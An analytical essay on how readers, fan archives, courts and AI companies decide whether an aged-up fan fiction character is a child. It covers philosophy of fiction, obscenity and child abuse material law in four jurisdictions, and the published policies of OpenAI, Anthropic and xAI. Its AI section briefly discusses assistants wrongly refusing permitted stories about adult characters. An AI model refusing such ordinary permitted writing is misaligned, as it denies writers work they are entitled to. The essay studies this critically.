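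Neither version covers stories that borrow someone else's hero. Lewis noted that many authors besides Conan Doyle have written about Holmes, and that many things are true in their stories only because they carry over from the originals. *On Canon* (Derksen and Hick, 2018) points out that facts also carry over between stories in the same series, both forward and backward. Holmes plays the violin in the first novel, so he can still play it in a later story that never mentions music. His brother Mycroft first appears years into the series, but Holmes must have had a brother all along. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis compared readers to students of history, who combine information from several sources. His example was a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire although his own tale never mentions it, because readers have learned about dragons elsewhere.

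Fan fiction relies on facts carried over from canon for nearly everything. The philosopher Stacie Friend proposes that whatever is true in reality is true in a story unless the work excludes it. A matching rule for fan fiction would be that whatever is true in canon is true in the fan story unless the author replaces it.

That rule needs one refinement, because replacing one fact usually means dropping others. If a fan moves the hero from a Scottish island to Tokyo, readers will assume, without being told, that he no longer takes the ferry to school. Similarly, readers who learn that a schoolboy is now forty will assume he has left school unless told otherwise. They are balancing closeness to canon against closeness to ordinary life, and Lewis gives no formula for weighing the two.

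### A twelve-year-old called twenty-five

Suppose a series of novels follows a twelve-year-old girl with an eight-year-old brother. A fan writes a mystery about a trophy missing from her school, and mentions in the opening line that she turned twenty-five in March. Nothing else has changed. She is still in the first year of secondary school with the same friends, her father signs the form for a museum trip, and her brother is still eight.

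Nothing here strictly contradicts the character's stated age, but a reader who accepts it also has to believe that the school put a grown woman in a class of twelve-year-olds, that her brother, who used to be four years younger than she is, is now seventeen years younger, and that her teachers and friends find none of this worth mentioning. A comedy might send a grown man back to school, but the joke would be that everybody noticed. Here the reader has to imagine a very strange world just to accept her stated age, and without that age the story is an ordinary one about a twelve-year-old.

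Readers are used to setting a statement aside in this way. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman, Ugly Dave, boasts of being better than anyone at riding, shearing and every other job on the station. The singer never admits that Dave is lying, but listeners who believed him would miss the point of the song. Readers treat mistakes similarly. The original *Star Trek* officially takes place in the twenty-third century, but a few remarks imply the twenty-second or the twenty-eighth. Derksen and Hick report that those remarks don't count as canon, although the rest of each episode does.

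Even philosophers who want to read as little as possible into a text accept that some of its statements can be untrue in the story. William D'Alessandro holds that nothing is true in a story except what the text states or what follows from it. But García-Carpintero observes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that D'Alessandro still allows for untrue statements, because a narrator may be unreliable or not mean them literally.

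A reader might prefer to accept both the stated age and the school, and say that the story contradicts itself. Lewis also covers contradictory fiction, which he divides into consistent fragments before asking what is true in each. For example, Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's only war wound in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. In his original paper, Lewis counted something as true in the whole story only if it was true in every fragment. By 1983 he preferred to count it if it was true in at least one, so it is true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder and true that it is in his leg, but not true that it is in both.

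The trophy story divides into two fragments, one that keeps the girl's stated age of twenty-five but not her childhood, and one that does the reverse. Under both of Lewis's methods, the stated age doesn't override the rest of the story. By his earlier method, her age is indeterminate, so the story doesn't establish that she is an adult. By his later method, it is true in the story that she is twenty-five and also that she is a child.

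The stated age also fails for a reason other than contradiction. *Poetic License* uses the term "alethic puzzle" for cases in which an author declares something true in a story and the reader rejects it as false. Weatherson (2004), in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, traces many such failures to higher-level concepts, which apply only because of more basic facts. A novelist can't make a room tidy by calling it tidy while describing dirty plates on the bed and coats on the floor, because tidiness is a matter of where things are.

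An author can make a character twenty-five simply by stating her age, but whether the story portrays an adult depends on what she is like and how she lives. The trophy story changes neither, so even a reader who accepts the stated age has no reason to think that the girl in the story is a different sort of person from the girl in the novels.

### Why the character has to stay recognisable

The trophy story is an extreme case, but its author kept the character recognizable, as all fan writers do. A story about a stranger with the girl's name would disappoint the people who searched for her. Uckelman, in *Fanfiction, Canon, and Possible Worlds*, notes that canon limits how far an author can transform the material while it remains "the same" in some suitable sense, and that fans enforce this limit by complaining when someone is out of character. Derksen and Hick cite a related test by the philosopher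 Amie Thomasson. For two authors to be writing about the same character, the later one must know the earlier character well and intend to bring that character into the new work. If the new version's properties are too different, it is a different character.

A fan can make a forty-year-old detective fifty-five and keep nearly everything readers like about him. Changing a child hero's age is harder because much of what readers recognise is the childhood. Each part of that childhood the author keeps in the story's present makes the character easier to recognise, but also more like the original child. The more the author keeps, the less a new stated age can change who the story is about.

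Aging up is still possible, since a character's childhood can carry over as her past. But how much of the child remains is a matter of degree, and no theory of fiction gives a point at which the child is gone. Lewis ranks worlds by how much they differ, but he leaves readers to judge the difference.

### If the stated age decides

A site or a reader could avoid these judgements by taking the author's word. The best philosophical support for doing so comes from Saul Kripke, who held that we stipulate what happens in a possible situation rather than discover it. Uckelman argues that this suits fan fiction better, on the whole, than Lewis's view of possible worlds as places that exist whether or not anyone describes them. If the novels stop when the girl from the bicycle shop is thirteen, a fan who writes about her at twenty-five decides what she is like, and nobody is in a position to say that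 the fan got it wrong.

Readers also trust stated ages nearly all the time. Jane Austen introduces Emma Woodhouse as nearly twenty-one, and García-Carpintero remarks that readers would reject a summary that made her fifty-one. Relying on the stated age is also more predictable than any other standard, because every reader sees the same number. It also means that adult characters with childish habits need no further proof of their age.

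This standard handles the trophy story worst, because it requires the reader to accept as an adult a character whom every other sentence presents as a child. Kripke's view helps less here than it first seems to. If the author's stipulations settle what happens in the story, then the school, the permission form and the eight-year-old brother are settled too, and nothing in the view gives the stated age priority over them. Uckelman objects more broadly that stipulation has no limit except contradiction, whereas fans do hold each other to canon.

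### If the canonical age decides

Under the opposite standard, a character who is twelve in canon is twelve in every fanwork, whatever age the author states. The best argument for it, made by critics of aging up, is that readers who know the character as a child will still picture a child. Writers also can't get around the standard by changing the stated age, and a moderator who knows the series can apply it without reading the fanwork closely.

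A supporter could use Thomasson's test to make this more precise. Either the woman in the fan story is close enough to the girl to be the same character, and readers will see the girl, or she has changed so much that she is a different character using the girl's name. Ronald Knox made a similar argument as a joke in a 1912 essay, proposing that Watson had made up the later Holmes adventures, partly because the detective's character and methods had changed. But growing older doesn't turn one character into another. Holmes is still the same character in 1903, many years after he first met Watson.

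This standard works worst for characters whom canon later shows as adults, because they have more than one canonical age. If the lowest age counts, a boy introduced as a pupil in a long-running series is always treated as a child, even in stories set after he grows up. The strictest anti view has the same problem. Using the highest age is worse, because he would then count as an adult even in a story set during his first week at school. The sensible choice is his age when the fan story takes place, but moderators would have to rely on the story to establish that, and under this standard they were supposed to ignore what it says.

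Unclear ages cause a different problem. Marvel Comics has a rule that one year passes in its main universe for every four or five years of publication. A sidekick who was fifteen in his first issue would be nineteen or twenty after two decades. Derksen and Hick report that, in practice, the rule has led to a confusing set of further rules and continual revisions. Owners also use handbooks and websites to announce facts that never appear in a story, and they sometimes retract them. Under a canonical-age standard, a new edition of a handbook could make an acceptable fan story unacceptable.

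People also disagree about who may settle such questions. Copyright law gives owners control over sequels, but Derksen and Hick argue that owners' authority over canon is only a custom, which fans sometimes refuse to follow. Many *Star Wars* fans never accepted the 1997 edit in which a bounty hunter shoots first. If the owner of a series announced that its apparent schoolchildren had been twenty all along, a strict version of the standard would require accepting that age, which has the same weakness as trusting the age a fan author gives.

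### If the whole portrayal decides

The remaining option is to judge a character's age from the whole story, treating the stated age as one piece of evidence. Some AI story services have adopted a standard like this, and apparent age matters under some laws. This approach gives the natural answer about the trophy story. It also allows the boy from the long-running series to be judged a child in a story about his first week and a man in one about his retirement. No canonical birthday is needed, because the judgment depends on what the particular story portrays.

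Its weakness is that it depends on the story portraying the character in some detail. A short scene like the chess argument on the train shows very little of her, even if the author adds that the girl is twenty-five. A reader who has never heard of the series will picture a woman, but a fan may still picture the girl from the novels.

It isn't obvious whose reading should count. Lewis's second version seems to favor the fans' reading, since the story came from their community. Gregory Currie, another philosopher of fiction, holds that what is true in a story depends on what an informed reader could reasonably infer, where an informed reader is someone who knows the relevant facts about the author's community. An informed reader of fan fiction knows the novels, but also knows that fans often write characters as older, and may take the stated age as an instruction to picture a woman. García-Carpintero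 discusses works such as Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, which support incompatible interpretations about equally well. The scene on the train may be another such case, and two careful readers could disagree about it without either being mistaken.

Moderators can use a presumption, such as AO3's in favour of adulthood, to decide cases where the evidence is inconclusive, but the presumption doesn't establish which reading is correct. A theory of fiction can't determine which presumption to use, because that depends on the harm done by each kind of error.

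If a three-hundred-year-old spirit looks, talks and behaves like a child, the story portrays a child. Anyone who relied on the spirit's stated or canonical age would have to call it an adult, because the two agree, but age reveals little about an ancient being with a childlike form.

Some of these spirits have the form of a child and the mind of a very old person, and readers may expect this without being told. The portrayal as a whole then doesn't indicate a single age, so people who use the standard have to decide how to treat the mixture. The spirit's wisdom alone can't settle the question, because its body is also part of the portrayal and is still a child's.

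## What the law says about invented minors in written fiction

Courts sometimes have to judge a character's age too, but only where a law makes it matter. Whether a sexual story about an aged-up character could be a crime depends on whether a country's law covers written text, whether it covers people who don't exist, and whether it goes by the character's stated age or the age portrayed. The United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom differ on all three points. Their best-known cases aren't about aged-up fan fiction, so any conclusion about it has to rest on rulings about other material.

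### The United States: images and words

American federal law treats child pornography and obscenity as separate crimes. The child pornography statute covers only a "visual depiction": an image made using a real minor, a computer-generated image indistinguishable from one of a real minor, or an image altered so that an identifiable minor seems to appear in it. It therefore doesn't cover a story without pictures. In *United States v. Arthur* (Higginson, 2022), a case about a website of stories and drawings, a federal appeals court wrote that both sides agreed on appeal that none of the charged material met the definition.

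Congress once banned sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered images that involved no real child and weren't obscene. In the United States, an apparent age under 18 isn't enough to make an invented picture criminal.

The Supreme Court held in 1973 that words alone can be obscene. Under *Miller v. California*, decided the same year, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex. The work must describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. It must also, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The federal statute on transporting obscene material, which *The Stories, the Website and Transportation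 of Obscene Material* (2015) quotes, lists books, pamphlets and letters alongside pictures and films, and it applies to material sent by computer.

The characters' ages aren't part of the *Miller* test, so age alone doesn't make a story obscene or lawful. Age matters indirectly, because a jury is more likely to find a story patently offensive if the character is a child. A separate federal statute makes age an element of the crime, even if the minor doesn't exist, but it covers only obscene visual depictions, such as drawings.

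### Three prosecutions over stories

Karen Fletcher ran a website that sold access to stories about the abuse and murder of children, most of which she had written. According to the Department of Justice's *Pennsylvania Woman Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced on Obscenity Charges* (2008), she pleaded guilty to six counts and received a $1,000 fine and five years' probation, the first six months in home detention. At the time, federal prosecutors had never won a conviction under current obscenity law for written words alone, according to the ABA Journal's *Text-Only Obscenity Issue Won't Be Litigated Due to Guilty Plea*. Because Fletcher pleaded guilty, no court ruled on whether words alone could support a conviction. Her lawyer said she had agoraphobia and couldn't sit through a long trial.

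Frank McCoy ran his website from Minnesota, but prosecutors charged him in Georgia, where investigators had found 18 of his stories on a suspect's computer. McCoy admitted sending the material and knowing it was sexual, and disputed only that it was obscene. An English professor testified that the stories had serious literary value under a narrow definition of the term. The judge, sitting without a jury, disagreed and convicted him in 2013.

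McCoy argued on appeal that the judge should have considered all of his stories together, because *Miller* refers to the work as a whole. In *United States v. McCoy* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit accepted the 18 stories as a fair sample of about 276, which the appeals judges had reviewed themselves. They found the plots "tenuous" and upheld the conviction, adding that a little literary value doesn't save a work that is predominantly obscene. The court didn't publish the decision as a precedent, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. McCoy was later sentenced to 121 months for possessing child pornography, not for writing stories, according to the Department of Justice announcement.

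Thomas Arthur's case matters most to anyone who hosts other people's writing. From the 1990s until 2019 he ran a partly paid website with more than 25,000 stories by several thousand authors. A jury convicted him on nine counts: three for drawings that authors used as profile pictures, five for stories that other people had written, and one for being in the business of selling obscene material. In 2022 the appeals court threw out one of the drawing counts and upheld the rest. Higginson contrasted the stories with *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*, novels that deal with child abuse but have far more than a thin plot.

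The trial court sentenced Arthur to 40 years and imposed the same total after the partial reversal. In *United States v. Arthur* (2024), the Fifth Circuit found that the sentence wasn't grossly disproportionate. At least 10 of those years must have been for drawings rather than text, because the six counts that didn't involve drawings carried at most five years each, or 30 years in all.

The 2022 ruling is also a weaker guide than its outcome suggests. The trial judge had excluded Arthur's only witness, a psychologist who would have testified about the material's value. All three appeals judges thought this was a mistake. Two were sure it hadn't affected the verdict, but the third, James Dennis, would have ordered a new trial on the remaining counts. The majority acknowledged that the lawyers had barely argued about the first two parts of the *Miller* test. The Supreme Court declined to hear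 the case in 2023.

Prosecutions like these are "very rare", according to Techdirt's *Court Finds Fantasy Stories Obscene*. All three concerned extreme violence against characters who were plainly children, so the courts had no reason to ask whether a stated adult age was credible. They also did not set rules for whole categories of fiction. In Arthur's case, the government argued that any drawing of an adolescent engaged in a certain kind of sexual conduct was a felony, however fictional. The court called this "untenable" because *Miller* requires judges to look at the particular work.

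In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated sexual material that shows no real child, although its judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law, according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). The Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state can't punish someone merely for keeping obscene material at home. Both rulings concern possession, so neither gives a company much protection for distributing such material to its users.

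AO3 describes it as "generally legal" in the United States to write and share fiction about crimes, including the sexual abuse of children, and it bases its rules on the law that applies in Manhattan. Its description fits these cases fairly well, though a story can still be obscene. Arthur's convictions also show that American law can hold a site's operator responsible for stories other people wrote. AO3 differs from Arthur's website, however, because it is free and its stories are mostly non-explicit.

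### Canada: a ban on some written material

Canada's Criminal Code counts some writing as child pornography, which it now calls "child sexual abuse and exploitation material". Since 1993 the definition has covered writing that advocates or counsels illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. In 2005 Parliament added writing whose "dominant characteristic" is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. Canadian prosecutors, unlike American ones, therefore don't have to prove that a story is obscene.

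The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the older version in *R v Sharpe* (2001), a case about a man who had photographs and stories he had written. The court held that a "person" in the definition can be imaginary. For pictures, it held that age is judged objectively, by whether a reasonable observer would see the person as under 18, not by what age the artist had in mind.

It would be natural to judge a character in a story the same way, ignoring the author's private belief that the character is twenty-five just as one would ignore an artist's belief about the age of a person in a drawing. A stated age is part of the text, but *Sharpe* doesn't settle how much weight it should have against the rest of the story.

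The court upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for works that someone creates alone and keeps strictly for personal use. A story written by a chatbot would probably not qualify, because the user didn't create it alone and the company may have a copy. The court also read the defence of artistic merit broadly, to cover anything that could reasonably be viewed as art. When Sharpe went back to trial in 2002, the judge acquitted him over the stories and convicted him over photographs.

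In 2005 Parliament also replaced the artistic merit defence with a narrower one. The accused must now have a legitimate purpose related to art, science, medicine, education or the administration of justice, and the material must not pose an undue risk of harm to anyone under 18.

The prosecution of the Quebec novelist Yvan Godbout tested these changes. He was charged in 2019 over a short passage about the abuse of a child in his horror novel, a retelling of "Hansel and Gretel" for adults. A Quebec Superior Court judge acquitted him in 2020 and found the 2005 wording on written material unconstitutional, because it was broad enough to catch a book that presents abuse as horrifying. A Quebec trial court's ruling doesn't bind judges in other provinces, so a writer in Ontario can't rely on it with much confidence.

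Everyone agreed that the character in Godbout's novel was a child, and the dispute was about the passage's purpose and its role in the book. The case therefore doesn't help with a story that gives an adult age to a character who still seems to be a child.

### Australia: a character said to be 18

In New South Wales, Australia, child abuse material includes material that "depicts or describes" a person who is, appears to be or is implied to be a child, in a sexual context and in a way that reasonable people would find offensive. "Describes" extends the law to text, and "appears to be" lets a court look past a character's stated age. The court must also consider any literary or artistic merit.

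The state's Supreme Court had already ruled on invented people in *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), which concerned sexual cartoons of the children from a well-known animated series. The defence argued that a cartoon character isn't a person, but the judge held that "person" included imaginary people, even ones drawn unrealistically.

Lauren Mastrosa, a Sydney author, wrote an erotic novel about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. She released it to advance readers in March 2025, and a complaint to the police led to her arrest. On 10 February 2026 a local court found her guilty of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material, according to 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026).

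The magistrate, Bree Chisholm, didn't treat the stated age as decisive. She found that the description left readers picturing a young child. The character behaved like a toddler and needed the care of one for much of the book. In sentencing, Chisholm referred to "such a young child", although the character was nominally an adult throughout.

This is close to judging the whole portrayal, but that approach isn't easy to apply here because the character was pretending. The hero of *Cosmic* remains a child because readers always know he is one, even when he fools strangers. By the same reasoning, a woman who acts like a toddler should remain a woman as long as readers stay aware that she is an adult acting. Chisholm evidently thought they would not. Someone who disagrees with the verdict could accept the legal test and still think that she misread the novel.

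Mastrosa's book had reached 21 readers. Her barrister told the court that she had planned to write an erotic book, not child abuse material, and had made a mistake. Prosecutors replied that the novel normalized abuse and fed a market for it. In April, Chisholm sentenced her to an 18-month community corrections order, served outside prison, and put her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison, Bolza reported in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*.

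Mastrosa appealed against the conviction and the sentence, and the district court listed the appeal for June 2026, according to Bolza in *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*. The reasoning described here comes only from the first court to hear the case, a local court whose decisions don't bind other judges.

Mastrosa's character was also her own invention, so the court had no canonical age to consider. The statute doesn't mention canon. If a fan story convincingly portrays a former pupil as a woman of forty, the definition doesn't make her a child just because she was twelve in the novels. But canon could still be used as evidence. A reader who knows the series may find that a sparsely described character is "implied to be" the child from the novels, while another reader sees an adult. A court would have to decide how much the reasonable reader knows about the source,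 which the courts in *McEwen* and the Mastrosa case did not have to do.

### The United Kingdom: the predominant impression

British law has the most explicit test for conflicting signs of age, but it applies only to pictures. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bans certain non-photographic pornographic images of children, such as drawings and cartoons, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The ban covers images of imaginary children. An image counts as showing a child if it conveys that impression, or if the "predominant impression" is of a child even though some of the physical characteristics shown are not a child's.

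Under this test, a drawing of the three-hundred-year-old spirit with the body of a nine-year-old would fairly clearly count as showing a child. The picture doesn't show the spirit's age in years, and one adult feature wouldn't outweigh a childlike figure. The test also doesn't require every feature to look adult, so a very short woman with a round face isn't a child in law if the image as a whole shows an adult.

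The 2009 offence covers images, so it doesn't apply to prose. A written story can fall under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which covers publishing anything that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. As in the United States, the characters' ages aren't part of the definition of obscenity, though they would affect how a jury saw the story. The Act provides a defence if publication is for the public good, including in the interests of literature.

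British prosecutors have also seldom used obscenity law against written fiction. In 2009 they dropped a case against a civil servant over a violent sexual story about the members of a pop group, who were real adults. That left the law on online stories largely untested by juries.

Recent British proposals about AI have mostly concerned images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to possess or supply an AI model made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence doesn't cover models that only generate text. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Online Safety Act 2023's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. At the time, the Act covered chatbots only in some circumstances, such as when users share their own characters with others.

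The Online Safety Act requires companies to deal with content that is already criminal. Applying its duties to every chatbot would give companies stronger reasons to prevent obscene stories, but wouldn't create a new offence of writing about an invented minor or add a test of apparent age for text. The Act's list of child abuse offences includes publishing obscene material that encourages certain crimes against children, and that material could be text.

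### One service, many countries

An AI company usually offers the same writing tool in all four countries, so the same story can raise different legal questions depending on who receives it.

| Jurisdiction | Does the law reach written stories? | Does it reach invented people? | How does it treat age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Yes, if obscene | Yes | Age is not part of the test for text |
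| Canada | Yes, without proof of obscenity | Yes | Objective test for pictures; less clear for prose |
| New South Wales, Australia | Yes | Yes | Covers anyone who appears or is implied to be a child |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if obscene | Yes | Predominant impression, for pictures only |

None of these laws makes a character's canonical age decisive or guarantees that a court will accept the stated age. A company that relied on the age given in a user's request would face its greatest legal risk in New South Wales. None of the four jurisdictions appears to require a company to refuse every sexual story about an aged-up canonical minor, since a character who is an adult in every respect isn't a child under any of their definitions.

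AO3 follows American law and makes users responsible for knowing their own country's law. It expects readers to avoid stories that are illegal where they live, and accepts no duty to delete them. This approach is harder for an AI company than for a host, because the user of a writing tool has no finished, labelled story to check first. A user in Sydney who asks for a story may commit an offence by receiving it.

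It is less clear when the company itself would be guilty. These criminal laws were written for people who make, possess or send material, and prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused knew what the material was. A company may not know about a particular story among millions. But because it designed and sells the system that wrote the story, it would have a harder time than a host arguing that the words were somebody else's. It would also find it harder to claim ignorance if users had repeatedly reported such stories.

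Obscenity law would also be hard to apply to a chatbot because *Miller* requires a court to judge the work as a whole, and a conversation between a user and a chatbot may have no obvious beginning or end. A court could treat the latest scene as the work, or everything the two have written over several months. That choice might determine whether the court finds serious literary value, and the company would have to decide what its chatbot writes next before anyone knew what the whole work would be.

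A company could adjust its tool to the user's country, as streaming services do with films. It would then have to know where users are, follow changes in each country's law, and explain why the same request gets different answers in Toronto and Chicago. Applying the strictest law everywhere is simpler, but the rules of one Australian state would then limit what adults in other countries can write. Somebody would also still have to decide whether a character appears to be a child under the New South Wales definition.

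## How general AI assistants treat such requests

No moderator reads a chatbot's story before the user does, so a company that runs a general assistant has to decide in advance how the assistant should treat a character whose age is in doubt. The assistant then has to apply that decision within seconds. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about their rules, which firmly prohibit sexual content involving minors but give little guidance on how to tell whether an invented character is a minor.

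### From policy to answer

An AI company controls what users see in several ways. Its usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and its behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own Claude's Constitution. Training shapes how the model actually behaves. The company also places a system prompt, a block of instructions that users don't normally see, ahead of each conversation. Software monitors conversations for violations, and the company can suspend or ban accounts.

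OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why a model may not follow a rule that the specification states clearly. The company usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation that users come up with. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that had only learned to avoid romance whenever a children's series came up would handle the clear cases correctly but refuse to write an anniversary dinner for two of the characters at sixty.

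### Two rules at OpenAI

In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, not even OpenAI through a system message. OpenAI can change a system-level rule with such a message, for example to suit a product or the user's age, but developers and users can't. The Spec also sorts disallowed content into three categories.

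| Category | What it includes | Who can change the rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Nobody | Non-graphic educational discussion, including personal accounts of abuse |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for causing harm; private personal data | Nobody | Editing or translating text the user supplies |
| Sensitive | Erotica; extreme gore | OpenAI | Suitable artistic, scientific, historical or news contexts; editing or translating text the user supplies |

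Sexual content involving minors is the only thing in OpenAI's prohibited category, and the ban applies "whether fictional or real". ChatGPT may translate or proofread restricted material, such as dangerous instructions, if the user pastes it in, because OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and could get it translated elsewhere. The company doesn't extend that reasoning to sexual content about minors. Whether a fan wants a finished draft proofread or a new story written, the response therefore depends on whether ChatGPT treats the characters as adults.

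Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model shouldn't write erotica about adults by default, but OpenAI allows exceptions for artistic and other suitable contexts. In the Spec's example, a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, and the model should write a romantic version that isn't graphic.

OpenAI's section on minors doesn't mention aged-up characters, so the model has to judge whether a character is an adult or a child to determine which rule applies. For example, a fan might ask for a scene in which a girl who is fourteen in the third book of a series is now thirty-five and quarrels with her business partner over a lease. The request isn't sexual, so neither the rule on minors nor the erotica rule matters. If the fan wants the two of them to fall in love, the model's judgment of her age starts to matter. If the model judges her to be an adult, the erotica rule limits how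 explicit the story can be but still allows her a love life. If it judges that the story still portrays a child, sexual content is prohibited regardless of the user's purpose or the developer's instructions.

The section gives no test for making that judgement. Its one worked example is a request about a pupil in the first year of high school. The request doesn't state an age, so the model has to infer it from the school year, and OpenAI clearly expects it to look beyond stated ages. But the example doesn't help with the reverse case, such as the trophy story, where the stated age is twenty-five and every other detail fits a twelve-year-old.

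Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and has a reasonable innocent reading. For example, if a user types a few words about legal insider trading, the model is supposed to explain the law instead of scolding. The section on minors doesn't settle whether the same approach applies when a character's age is unclear. OpenAI also tells the model to default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict, which suggests caution but doesn't quite cover uncertainty about a fact such as a character's age.

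In a long story, the model could lose access to the passage that establishes the characters' ages. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down and gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. If the first chapter explains that the pupils left school twenty years ago, the model could have only their names by chapter thirty.

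### The 2026 revision and the shelved adult mode

OpenAI replaced that version of the Spec in stages during 2026, releasing the newest version on 29 October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganized the document around underlying values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The older text didn't explicitly cover aged-up characters.

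The ban has probably not changed much. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the official list of changes, which includes new guidance on using context and the removal of most instructions about style. The summary mentions no change to the rule on minors. An intermediate version of 18 August clarified how models should deal with teenagers, but that concerns the age of the user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

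Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The older example of the high school pupil has the same weakness, because everyone agrees that the character is a child, while fans disagree about characters who used to be children. OpenAI conceded that its models don't yet fully reflect the revised text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

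OpenAI came closer to changing its rule on erotica. After the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and in October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. Child-safety advocates objected, and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust the company's age filters, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI delayed the feature twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In early September the feature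 still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

This argument was mostly about who would read the material. An adult mode would have loosened the erotica rule for adult users but not the ban on sexual content about minors, which is a root-level rule that no system message can change. It would still have made mistakes about a character's age more serious. If ChatGPT now mistakes a child character for an adult, the erotica rule should still keep the story from being graphic. Adult mode would remove that safeguard for its users.

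### Anthropic's rule on reinterpreting a request

Anthropic's usage policy bans sexualizing minors, including in fiction and roleplay. The company also publishes the core system prompt for its website and phone apps, which shows in more detail how it wants Claude to reason. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the version dated 1 September. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own prompts, so these instructions may not apply to those products.

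Claude must never create "romantic or sexual content" involving minors. The word "romantic" makes this rule broader than OpenAI's ban. Read literally, it excludes even chaste teenage love stories, which Wattpad still accepts and AO3 doesn't require authors to label with a warning. Whether Claude treats the characters as adults therefore matters even for stories without sexual content, such as one in which two former classmates marry.

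In its prompt, Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, or anyone older who is legally a minor in their region. This is harder to apply to a fictional character than to a real person, because "their region" could mean the place where the story is set. The prompt doesn't explain how to treat a nineteen-year-old in an imaginary kingdom where people come of age at twenty-one.

Under Anthropic's instructions, if Claude notices that it is mentally reframing a request to make it appropriate, "that reframing is the signal to REFUSE". Anthropic seems to be guarding against a model that, in trying to be helpful, settles on a harmless reading that the request doesn't support.

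This is close to the reverse of AO3's presumption of adulthood. If a request named two pupils from a school series and asked for a love story, with no sign of when it takes place, AO3's volunteers would presume that the characters are adults. Claude would have to add that assumption itself to make the request acceptable, which the instruction warns against. The same reasoning applies to the trophy story. A model that relied on the number twenty-five and ignored the classroom, the permission form and the little brother would be reinterpreting the request to make it acceptable. But a retired ferry captain with grown-up children is clearly an adult without any reinterpretation, even if he first appeared as a cabin boy.

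The instruction is harder to follow between those cases, because every reader has to fill in some of what an author leaves out. Anthropic presumably considers suspect only the inferences that a model makes because they would make the request permissible. Outsiders can check whether a story contains a forbidden scene much more easily than they can tell why a model read it a particular way.

The next instruction in the prompt forbids Claude from filling gaps in a request with assumptions that make the request look safer. It covers content directed at a minor, such as a message to a child, so it doesn't directly govern characters in a story for adults. Anthropic is more trusting about users, and Claude should assume they are capable adults unless it suspects that it is talking to a minor. It should also be happy to write about fictional characters.

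Once Claude has refused something for reasons of child safety, it must treat later requests in the same conversation with extreme caution. If it mistakes a writer's forty-year-old characters for pupils, it may then be warier about the next chapter too. The writer may not learn what went wrong, because Anthropic tells Claude to state the principle behind a refusal but not how it recognized the problem. Anthropic's reasoning is that describing the boundary teaches people how to get around it. On AO3, by contrast, the author of a mislabelled story gets an email and can appeal.

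The published prompt is also incomplete. According to output Claude gave the programmer Simon Willison, the core prompt in a real session is followed by further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's description of its own instructions isn't the best evidence, but Willison concluded that Anthropic had left important parts unpublished. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Fable 5.2, and may have revised the prompt for it.

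### xAI and Google

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took a more trusting line in an instruction that it published itself. The technology site Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that the instruction told Grok to assume good intent when a user's words leave someone's age unclear.

This has some merit, because adults often use youthful words for one another, and a tool that treated every such word as proof of childhood would misread a lot of ordinary speech. But a user can mean no harm and still be asking about a child, so a charitable view of the user doesn't establish that the character is an adult. Grok also can't correct a wrong guess by changing a label, as AO3 can.

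The instruction, as reported, also concerns ambiguous words, but the name of a character from a children's series usually isn't ambiguous, because anyone who knows the series knows roughly how old the character is in canon. The new story may have changed that age, and assuming good intent doesn't help determine whether it has.

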